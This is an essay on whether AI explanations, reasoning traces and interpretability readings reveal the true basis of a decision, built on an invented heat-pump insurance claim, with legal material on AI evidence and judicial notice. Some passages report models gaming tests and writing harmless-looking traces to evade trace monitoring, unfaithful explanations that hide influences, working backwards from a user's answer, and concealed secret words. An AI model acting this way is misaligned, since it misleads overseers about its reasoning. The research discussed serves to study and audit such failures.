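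Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal activity showed that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. But when asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school.

Barez and colleagues extend the objection to reasoning traces. They count a trace as a faithful explanation only if its steps are relevant to the answer, the answer depends on them, and no decisive factor is missing. They also ask for sound reasoning, but allow that a model may itself reason badly. A trace can fail when a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. A trace may also describe only one of several internal routes that the model used at once to reach its answer. When researchers deleted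 the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12, so that step had made little difference. Such deletions are imperfect evidence because a model may behave oddly when given a trace it would never have written.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial school mathematics, where software could check every step, did not reliably produce valid traces when their answers were correct. The paper adds that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its trace is invalid.

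The opposing findings concern a somewhat different question. The work on complex hints shows that a trace can contain steps the model needs. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted sentences directly in traces, for instance that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted him. It reports that traces affect outputs, but models don't disclose this when they explain themselves. A trace can therefore contribute to an answer without fully explaining it, and an explanation written afterwards can be worse than the trace.

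The Dutch authority's general claim therefore seems too strong. The reports that Plunkett and colleagues collected were better than guesses, which suggests that the models had some usable information about what drove their choices. But the legal conclusion doesn't depend on the general claim. The law requires disclosure of the procedure actually applied to one person's data, and a report that is fairly accurate on average across hundreds of features doesn't establish what that procedure was. An organisation can use the model's account to decide what to test, and disclose what the tests confirm.

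The researchers in these experiments didn't ask models where they had learned something. GPT-4o could report that Macbeth cares about ceilings, but no one asked it which training examples taught it that. A model that truthfully reports assuming 15 years may still be unable to identify where it learned the figure.

Barez and colleagues also respond to the complaint that nobody holds people to this standard. They argue that in important matters, others can check a person's reasons against documents and other evidence, while organisations often use a model's reasoning traces without a similar check. Developers can also inspect a model's internal activity, which nobody may do to an employee.

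### How far developers rely on traces

Developers and safety researchers mainly use traces to watch for misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues cite work in which researchers found from traces that AI agents were gaming their tests. When the researchers penalised suspicious traces during training, the models learned to write harmless-looking ones and kept gaming the tests. Monitoring traces is useful even if it catches only some of the attempts, but a letter to a customer has to meet a much stricter requirement because it must contain the fact that decided her case.

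Many researchers nevertheless treat traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the methods or safety arguments depended on the trace being a true account of the model's reasoning. Developers have sometimes been more cautious. In documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic admits that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." Mayne and colleagues conclude that safety methods based on overseeing a model's reasoning lack empirical grounding.

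### Testing the reason for the €1,500

The insurer might ask its system to explain the payment and get the answer that the ten-year-old pump was poorly maintained and had little value left.

To run a hint experiment, the insurer copies the file and adds a note saying that it settled the customer's earlier claim using a service life of 12 years. Suppose the system assumes 12 years in 14 of 20 runs with the note, paying €750 each time, and in one of 20 runs without it. Only five of those 14 explanations mention the note. The other nine make up 45% of the runs with the note. Subtracting the 5% that would have assumed 12 years anyway leaves 40 percentage points in which the system followed the note without disclosing it. The insurer should also try a note that raises the payment. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) similarly tests medical reasoning with hints to both right and wrong answers.

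This result concerns the system's explanations in general. It doesn't prove that the owner's letter left anything out, because her file contained no such note. It does mean that the insurer can't treat a document's absence from the letter as evidence that the document had no effect. The explanation also has the opposite fault, which a hint experiment can't detect. It mentions the assessor's finding, although the earlier ablations showed no visible effect of the assessor's note on the service life.

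The prediction test detects that fault. The insurer gives a claims handler the file, the payment and some altered claims, and asks what the system would pay for each altered claim. The table compares the system's explanation with a plainer one, "price × (1 − age ÷ 15); maintenance made no difference". The last column shows the payment the system made most often.

| Change to the claim | Prediction from the system's explanation | Prediction from the plainer one | Payment |
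|---|---|---|---|
| The pump is five years old | More than €1,500 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| The pump is well maintained | More than €1,500 | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| The pump cost €6,000 | Unclear | €2,000 | €2,000 |

The system's explanation misleads the reader about maintenance, while the plainer one gets all three right. On single runs, the plainer one would still be right only about 65% of the time, because the system assumed a service life of 15 years in 13 of the 20 original runs. The insurer should disclose this variation in the letter or, better, settle on one documented service life.

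An explanation can pass the prediction test and still give the wrong source. If the system had added that the 15 years came from an industry table, the claims handler would have made the same three correct predictions, even though the system never received such a table. To catch the false claim, the insurer has to check the record, which contains no table. The insurer can then get the formula from the recorded values, the statement about maintenance from the ablations, and the fact that there is no source for the 15 years from the record, all without relying on the model's own account.

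## Reading the basis from the model's internal activity

The tests so far compare what goes into the model with what comes out. Someone who has the model's weights can also examine what happens in between. As a language model processes a claims file, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in every layer. Researchers call these lists activations, or internal activity. They can record the activity, change part of it and let the model finish to see whether that part affected the answer.

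Ideally, the insurer could use these methods to find out whether the 15 years came from memory and whether the assessor's note had any influence. The methods can do this for some short prompts, but they are far from reliable for a whole claims file.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates one thing from a model's activity. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a recipe for a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct:

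1. For each question, take one correct answer and one wrong answer, preferably a wrong one that the model itself produced.
2. Give the model the question with each answer, and record the activity at the last token in every layer.
3. For each layer, train a classifier that multiplies every number in the activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct.
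4. Choose the layer whose classifier does best on a separate set of questions, then measure it on new ones.

A developer could adapt this method to sort answers by source, using the fact-changing test to label the training examples. The developer would then have to test the probe on unfamiliar kinds of documents, because a claims file is very different from the encyclopaedia passages used in most research.

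Results on correctness probes suggest that this last step could fail. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a simple classifier that used only ten surface properties of the answers did as well as probes or better on new data. The paper also compared probes with how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no" when it was asked to verify an answer. That preference alone ranked valid answers above invalid ones with a score between 0.887 and 0.980, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding a probe raised the score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. A source probe could also rely on surface properties. If the remembered answers in its training examples were mostly round numbers, it might classify any round number, such as 15 or 20, as remembered.

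A probe can also find information that the model never uses, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. The assessor's note is in the file, so a probe for poor maintenance would probably detect it even if that information had no effect on the payment. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to remove the part of the model's activity that carries it and see whether the payment changed.

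### Features and attribution graphs

A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. To look for things they didn't anticipate, researchers need to read the activity as a whole, which is difficult because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. They therefore train a second network to rewrite the activity in terms of features, only a few of which are active at any time. The full set of features is called a sparse dictionary. People label each feature by reading texts in which it is active, so one might be labeled "Texas" and another "capital cities".

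In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use features to build a replacement model, in which more readable components stand in for part of the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how features affected one another between the prompt and a particular word of the answer. Wherever the replacement differs from the original, the graph contains an error node that nobody can interpret. The graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by suppressing or swapping features in the original.

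One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The graph also linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

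A medical example is closer to a decision about a person. The model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about in a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure and abdominal pain. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed active features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name, and the pregnancy contributed most to activating them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

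### Signs that a model knows an answer

For the heat pump, it would help to know whether the model had learned a service life or was guessing. Lindsey and colleagues found relevant features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about someone familiar, such as what sport Michael Jordan plays, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. If it is about an invented name, Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features, the model named sports for Batkin, including chess.

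The same features can be active when the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Heat pumps are a familiar topic, so the "known" features might well be active whether the model had learned the 15-year figure from a hundred manuals or was making up a plausible one. An insurer could send a claim to a person when these features are inactive, but it should not treat their activity as evidence for the figure. The features also explain only part of the model's behaviour. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

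### Stated reasons that differ from the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. The model's own explanation was wrong because it described carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but separately learned how to add.

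Another example matters more for contested decisions. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's written reasoning consistently ended with the new one.

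An insurer's system could do something similar if the heat-pump file included a claims handler's estimate of €1,500. The system might work backwards from that amount to the service life that produces it, 15 years, and then present the calculation in the usual order. The insurer could test for this without looking inside the model, by changing the estimate to €2,250 and checking whether the service life rises to 20 years.

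### How a model places a citation

Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, to find out what makes it cite a document. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. At the end of the answer, they measured the difference between the model's scores for an opening bracket, which would start a citation, and for a full stop.

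They then copied the activity of one component from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. The effect is

score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the difference between the bracket and the full stop. If it is +4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and −2 after patching, the score is 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. That component alone restores a quarter of the tendency to cite.

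No single component controlled citing. The most helpful attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, typically each restored 10% to 30% of the tendency to cite. Yet disrupting one important head removed more than 60% of it, so several conditions apparently have to hold at once. One is that a name in the question matches a name in the document. The model marks "Uganda" in the document and carries the mark over to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activity at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded the same in both runs.

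The activity at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive for the citation. One would expect it to matter most if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering. They did not trace how the model found the answer, so it may still have come from the document. They also studied only one small model in detail, mostly with a single document at a time.

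Making the citing components 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. This confirms that these were the right components, but it should also worry anyone who relies on citations, because a developer could use the same adjustment to add citations to an insurer's letters without making the system use its documents any more.

### Words the model is ready to produce

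In July 2026, Anthropic published a different way of reading activity, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to list the words that a model is ready to produce at some point, even if it never does. The calculation is

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

where

- h is the activity at one position in one layer;
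- J describes how small changes in that layer affect the final layer, on average over 1,000 prompts;
- norm rescales the result;
- U converts final-layer activity into a score for each token the model can produce;
- softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

When the model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the model's internal activity with "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

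A word may still appear in the lens without affecting the answer. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 received passages in several languages, and when the passage was in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In a claims file, "neglected" could likewise appear in the lens without affecting the payment.

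The lens can also read only part of the activity, and that part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation. It matters a great deal for reasoning with unstated steps, but recalling a simple fact such as "heat pumps last 15 years" may not depend on it. The evidence on recall is mixed. With the strongest lens content removed, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, but it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on trivia questions without options.

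Numbers are a further difficulty, because number words worked poorly in tests that swapped one country, month, animal or number for another. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a form that the lens misreads. Yet when Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order. The insurer could therefore conclude very little if the lens didn't show 15, but if it did, the 15 would be worth testing with a swap.

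### Turning activity into text

Other tools describe activity in whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two trained models. The verbaliser turns a piece of activity into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activity from that text alone. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets out, training maximises

cos(reconstructor(verbaliser(h)), h)

where h is the original activity. The cosine is 1 if the recovered activity points in the same direction as the original. Since unrelated pieces of activity can also look fairly similar, the paper subtracts their average similarity, the floor, and rescales:

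adjusted score = (cosine − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

With a cosine of 0.9 and a floor of 0.6, for example, the adjusted score is 0.75.

A high score means that the text contains enough information to recover the activity, but the text may still describe it wrongly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare this to the problem with written reasoning, where people also mistake text that accompanies a process for a report on it. If the verbaliser wrote "an old boiler" whenever the activity concerned an old heat pump, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for and recover the activity perfectly, but a claims handler reading it would conclude that the system had valued the wrong appliance.

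Test results fit this concern. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the generated text identified the right piece of activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activity. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training made the texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Their training method kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

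The tools can still provide leads. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one to models that developers had trained to conceal a secret word. The tool described how each model's activity differed from the original model's, and it recovered the word for most of them. These results were easy to check because the researchers knew the secret words, whereas confirming that a system "recalled a typical service life" would require a separate experiment.

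### What a reading costs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They say that even in these cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model did. The graphs also don't explain why the model drew on particular parts of the text at each step, so they could not show why it used the user's figure in the cosine problem.

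An experienced researcher usually understands a graph within one or two hours, and checking it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, and a claims file can contain thousands of words. At two hours each, analyzing 10,000 disputed payments would take 20,000 hours, and three quarters of the graphs might yield no useful explanation. By comparison, rerunning a claim with a changed file needs little more than computing time.

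All of these methods require access to the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models don't normally give their customers. An insurer that rents a closed model would need the provider to apply the methods. Anthropic (2025) has released software that generates attribution graphs for open models, but those graphs would not explain a closed model's decision.

Even a complete and accurate reading would not identify a source for the 15-year figure. It might show that features for heat pumps and service lives led to "15" and that the file contributed nothing. The insurer would then know that the model had recalled or guessed the figure, but not which page the model had learned it from.

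### Whether to use a reading in a dispute

These methods are best used to check other disclosures. If the insurer's letter says the system derived the payment from the policy, but a graph suggests it worked backwards from an estimate, the insurer has a reason to change the estimate and run the claim again. A reading can also suggest influences that nobody thought to remove from the file.

A graph might help even where ablation fails because an industry table and the model's training both give 15 years. It could in principle show one route from the table and another from memory, as the Dallas graph showed two routes to "Austin". This would matter to a regulator who wants to know whether the system reads its tables at all.

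Failing to find a factor is much weaker evidence than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method has a significant chance of missing the computation that matters. An insurer therefore can't show that the assessor's note played no part in the decision by pointing out that it doesn't appear in a graph.

There is a case for giving the owner the reading too. She has a right to know how the system reached the payment, and a graph comes from the model itself, whereas a generated explanation may only sound right. But the published diagrams are, in the researchers' words, "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Someone chose which features to group and what to call them, and the owner cannot check those choices. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust, and a diagram of a model's "thoughts" could easily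 do the same.

The insurer should keep such a diagram, because a court-appointed expert with access to the model could examine it properly. The letter to the owner should report what happened when the insurer changed the file, for example that the payment rose to €2,250 when the file documented a service life of 20 years. She can understand that without knowing what a feature is, and she can ask the insurer to repeat the test in front of someone she trusts.

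## What a model's knowledge is worth as evidence

The tests described so far can show that the 15-year service life came from the model's training, but not whether heat pumps last 15 years. If the owner sues and the insurer defends its payment with the model's figure, the court has to decide whether that figure counts as evidence.

Judges and officials also know things nobody has proved to them, so the law had rules for this long before language models existed. An extra-record fact is a fact a decision-maker relies on that isn't in the evidence the parties have seen. The basic rule is that parties must be able to answer the facts that count against them. The rule is partly a matter of respect, but it also prevents mistakes, since the owner knows more about her heat pump than the insurer or the court.

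### Facts that nobody has to prove

A court can accept some facts without proof by taking judicial notice of them. Under Rule 201 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the fact must not be open to reasonable dispute, either because people in the court's area generally know it or because anyone can readily and accurately determine it from sources whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. For example, a court could notice that 7 June 2024 was a Friday. A party who asks in time is entitled to be heard on whether notice is proper, even if the court has already taken it. In a civil case, the jury must accept a noticed fact as conclusive, which is a good reason for the strict test.

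American agencies have more freedom. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may base a decision on official notice of a material fact outside the record, but a party who asks in time must get a chance to show that the fact is wrong. The Act doesn't restrict official notice to indisputable facts, so an agency can use what its staff have learned from similar cases. The provision covers only formal hearings, which many agency decisions don't involve.

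A party can't rebut what an agency relied on without knowing what it was. In *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1937), to value a telephone company's property for each of several years, the commission had adjusted an earlier valuation for price trends. It had looked up the trends itself and did not disclose the evidence for them. The US Supreme Court held that this denied the company a fair hearing.

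The 15-year figure would fail the test for judicial notice, because credible sources can disagree about how long heat pumps last and a language model's accuracy can reasonably be questioned. An agency that appraised heat pumps could perhaps take official notice of a service life it knew from its own files. It would have to tell the owner the figure, show her the basis for it, and consider her evidence that her pump would have lasted 20 years. If the figure came from a model's weights, the agency could still tell her the figure and consider her evidence, but it would have no basis to show her.

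### A tribunal's mistaken research

Decision-makers can break the basic rule without using AI. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)*, the Upper Tribunal held in March 2026 that the first hearing of an appeal over Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, was procedurally unfair. The tribunal at that hearing had done its own research, got an incorrect result, and relied on it to judge the appellant's credibility without giving the appellant a chance to comment.

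The published summary doesn't mention AI, and the unfairness would have been the same whether the wrong result came from a reference book or a chatbot. The tribunal would also have been at fault for not disclosing correct research, though the appellant might have found it harder to show that the failure mattered. In practice, mistakes in undisclosed research are more likely to go unnoticed, because the person whose credibility is at stake is often the one who could spot them.

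### The judge and the solar panels

A Dutch case from June 2024 closely resembles the heat pump example. A homeowner claimed that his neighbours' roof extension had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. The judge could not determine the exact loss from what the parties had supplied, so he estimated it, as Dutch law allows. His figures for the average life of solar panels and the average price of electricity came partly from ChatGPT. *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (Van Duin and Rietveld, 2025) reports that he also relied partly on ChatGPT to find that damaged insulation could not be reused.

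ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so these figures came from what it had learned in training. CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* notes that the judgment doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or the prompts. The word "partly" makes it even harder to tell what the estimate was based on.

Dutch lawyers disagree about what the judge should have done. According to *Judge uses ChatGPT*, a commentary by the law firm FLIB, the Dutch Supreme Court had already ruled that parties must have enough opportunity to comment on information a judge uses to estimate damages. Judges who find something on the internet must likewise tell the parties and ask for a response. FLIB says the dominant view is that the same applies to ChatGPT. Van Duin and Rietveld attribute a similar position to Ernste and to Janssen and Ortolani, who think using ChatGPT could be acceptable if its output had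 been part of the debate between the parties.

Van Duin and Rietveld reject the comparison between a judge who uses ChatGPT and one who googles, because the parties can open, date and criticise a web page, while ChatGPT's output is not an original, verifiable source. They therefore see little point in asking the parties to comment on that output, especially if the version and the prompt aren't disclosed. They consider a chatbot unsuitable by definition for finding facts, even now that ChatGPT can search, because its answer still isn't the original source, though the pages it links to may be.

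They are right that the parties can't usefully discuss where ChatGPT got its figure. But the homeowner could have disputed the figure without knowing that, for example with the manufacturer's data or an installer's statement. If the judge had told both sides what lifespan he intended to use and invited evidence, they might have supplied a proper source or agreed on a number, which would have been a much better basis for the estimate than the chatbot. If they had said nothing, the judge's figure would still have had no source, and inviting evidence would not have made it any more reliable.

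### The award with invented authorities

In *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a court annulled an arbitrator's award. In August 2025, the arbitrator had dismissed a C$1,225,000 claim against a Quebec health authority because it missed a 90-day deadline. The only legal authorities he cited were a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier award, and none of them existed. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

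The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 because it found that the arbitrator had, more likely than not, delegated his authority to decide. An error of law is not a ground for annulment there, but people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that arbitrator make the decision. The court accepted that arbitrators may use reliable AI tools for assistance, much as judges use law clerks, but they may not let the tools determine the decision. It did not require expert evidence that he had used AI, because invented authorities can be sufficient evidence of this.

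The arbitrator later gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*. He said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and failed to check them. If that is true, the decision was his own, but the citations were unfaithful in the sense used earlier, because they played no part in his reasoning. A reader could not have told from the award which account was true. To rely on such an account, an arbitrator would need a record of the drafts and prompts.

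The court also said it would not annul every award with erroneous references. It would consider how serious the failing was and how it affected the integrity of the process and the award itself. A reasoned decision might stand if the use of AI was minimal or the errors were peripheral. In the heat-pump case, an invented reference for the history of heat pumps would be peripheral, but the unsourced service life determines the payment.

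A similar test of importance applies elsewhere. Mayer Brown expects that an English court could set aside an award if the arbitrators introduced invented authorities without letting the parties respond, but only if they might well have reached a different conclusion otherwise. It also says AI-generated evidence could be a ground for annulment in France if it determined the outcome and the parties had no chance to debate it.

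### Ordering disclosure of the prompts

Judges and arbitrators normally keep their deliberations secret, so it is hard to find out how they used a chatbot. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, a commentary on *ARIHQ*, interprets the judgment as showing a way past that secrecy. If a decision contains invented authorities or other signs of generative AI, a court may be justified in requiring the decision-maker to explain how they used it and disclose their prompts. This is the commentator's view of where the court's reasoning leads, and other courts may not go as far.

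Prompts can reveal that someone asked a leading question. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case in which an expert witness for 3M produced about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history during questioning. He had asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault." The jury found 3M 30% at fault. In a case against Shell, a federal magistrate judge ordered Shell's opponent to hand over an expert's prompts as part of the expert's method, but the order is on hold while the district judge reviews it. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed requiring disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

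In the heat pump case, the prompt would show whether the insurer had asked how long heat pumps normally last or for a service life that supports a payment of €1,500. Either request could produce the answer "15 years", but a court should give that answer almost no weight if it came from the second request.

### Allegations that no court tested

*LaPaglia v Valve* settled nothing about AI in arbitration, though it is often cited as a case on that subject. James LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the gaming platform Steam, and asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* reproduces his main allegations. He claimed that the award contained statements about Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and Chinese competition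 that were not in the record and had no source. He also claimed that the statement about Roblox was false, and that all this showed the arbitrator had relied on AI.

A law clerk working for his lawyer had also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the wording suggested so. Valve replied that this was the only purported evidence of AI use. Reynolds reports in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that Valve also argued that people, too, write awkwardly and get facts wrong. The judge dismissed the case because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for federal jurisdiction, so she never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it would have mattered.

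If the award used material facts that neither side had presented, LaPaglia had lost the chance to answer them, whether a person or an AI wrote the paragraph. That complaint about the record might not have been enough to overturn the award, since American courts overturn arbitral awards only on narrow grounds, but it was clearer than a complaint about the style of the prose. ChatGPT's answer about who wrote the paragraph was an unsourced assertion by a model, the same defect he alleged in the award.

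### Proposed Rule 707

In the United States, the most ambitious attempt to regulate machine output as evidence is the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It builds on Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses. Under Rule 702, an expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. If an expert relies on an AI tool, the court examines the tool under Rule 702.

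Rule 702 may not apply if someone without expertise presents the output. In an example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no American rule of evidence squarely prevents this. The first version of Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to such "machine-generated" evidence.

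The draft rule drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. Much of the criticism concerned its scope. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers, but AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, pointed out that a thermometer reading is vastly different from a Google Maps search result, and feared that courts would apply the rule inconsistently. Proskauer summarises further concerns that the rule would make routine evidence such as location data harder to use, and that only wealthy parties could afford the experts needed to comply.

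Other critics disagreed about whether the rule was needed. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the proposal addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the goal but argued the text would encourage unreliable evidence. One witness wanted standards written for machines instead of standards borrowed from the vocabulary of human experts (testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

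The committee responded with a narrower draft. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets it out:

- It covers output from artificial intelligence, not everything machine-generated, if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person.
- The party offering it must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof.
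- That party must give the other side reasonable notice and a fair opportunity to respond.
- The rule doesn't apply to facts that a court may judicially notice.

The draft's explanatory note makes the judicial notice exception ambiguous. The text exempts facts that are subject to judicial notice, but the note describes the exception as covering cases in which the reliability of the AI process is subject to judicial notice. The text is safer. A court that took judicial notice of the length of a calendar year would admit one indisputable fact, but a court that took judicial notice of a language model's reliability might admit anything the model produced.

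On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule and to hear from technical and legal experts first. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which supervises the committee's work, sent the rule back for further study in June. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panelists at the experts' meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software. The companies' warnings reported in N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* were about deepfakes (forged recordings and images), which a separate proposal covers.

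By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*), so American courts have to work with the existing rules for now. The draft is still useful as a list of what a sceptical judge might want to know about a model's figure.

### What could replace cross-examination

If an engineer testified that heat pumps last 15 years, the owner's lawyer could ask where the figure came from, whether it covered the owner's type of pump, and whether the engineer had ever given a different figure. A lawyer could ask a model the same questions, but its answers would only be more unsourced text.

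Furman's draft note would therefore have courts judge reliability by other evidence: whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the court should usually find that the party offering those results has not shown the method to be reliable. The party might still succeed with an expert who explains the training and with validation studies that show a low error rate.

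Even then, the owner may have trouble challenging the figure before a jury. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether an opponent could meaningfully test such output at trial without a sponsoring expert to question. The draft note suggests that an opponent could point out earlier inconsistencies in the output. In the invented heat-pump case, the owner could cite the runs in which the insurer's replay gave 20 years.

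### Measuring accuracy on similar questions

The insurer could test how often its model is right about service lives. It could ask the model, without search or documents, about 200 types of appliance with well-documented service lives, and count an answer as correct if it is within one year of the documented figure. If the model got 144 right, its accuracy would be 72%, give or take about six percentage points.

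The insurer's standard for a correct answer matters a great deal. If it accepted any answer within 20%, 15 years would count as correct for a pump that lasts 18, although the error would cost the owner €500. Even a one-year error would change her payment by roughly €200.

The test questions also have to resemble the one in dispute. If the model's answers were right for only 11 of the 20 heating appliances in the test, its accuracy for them would be 55%. With so few examples, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The insurer could not fairly quote the 72% to the owner without mentioning this.

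The hardest problem is that the insurer can test the model only on appliances that already have good published figures, and it doesn't need the model for those. The training text probably covers these appliances best, so the model may do worse on the others. A validation study is therefore weaker evidence of the model's accuracy on the appliances for which the insurer needs it.

### Calibration

The insurer can also ask the model for a percentage confidence in each answer, or compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. The model is well calibrated if these percentages match how often it is right, for example if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

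In the same invented test, the model's 200 answers fall into three groups:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 points |

The usual summary, called expected calibration error, weights each group's gap by its share of the answers:

(100 ÷ 200) × 15 + (60 ÷ 200) × 5 + (40 ÷ 200) × 0 = 9 points

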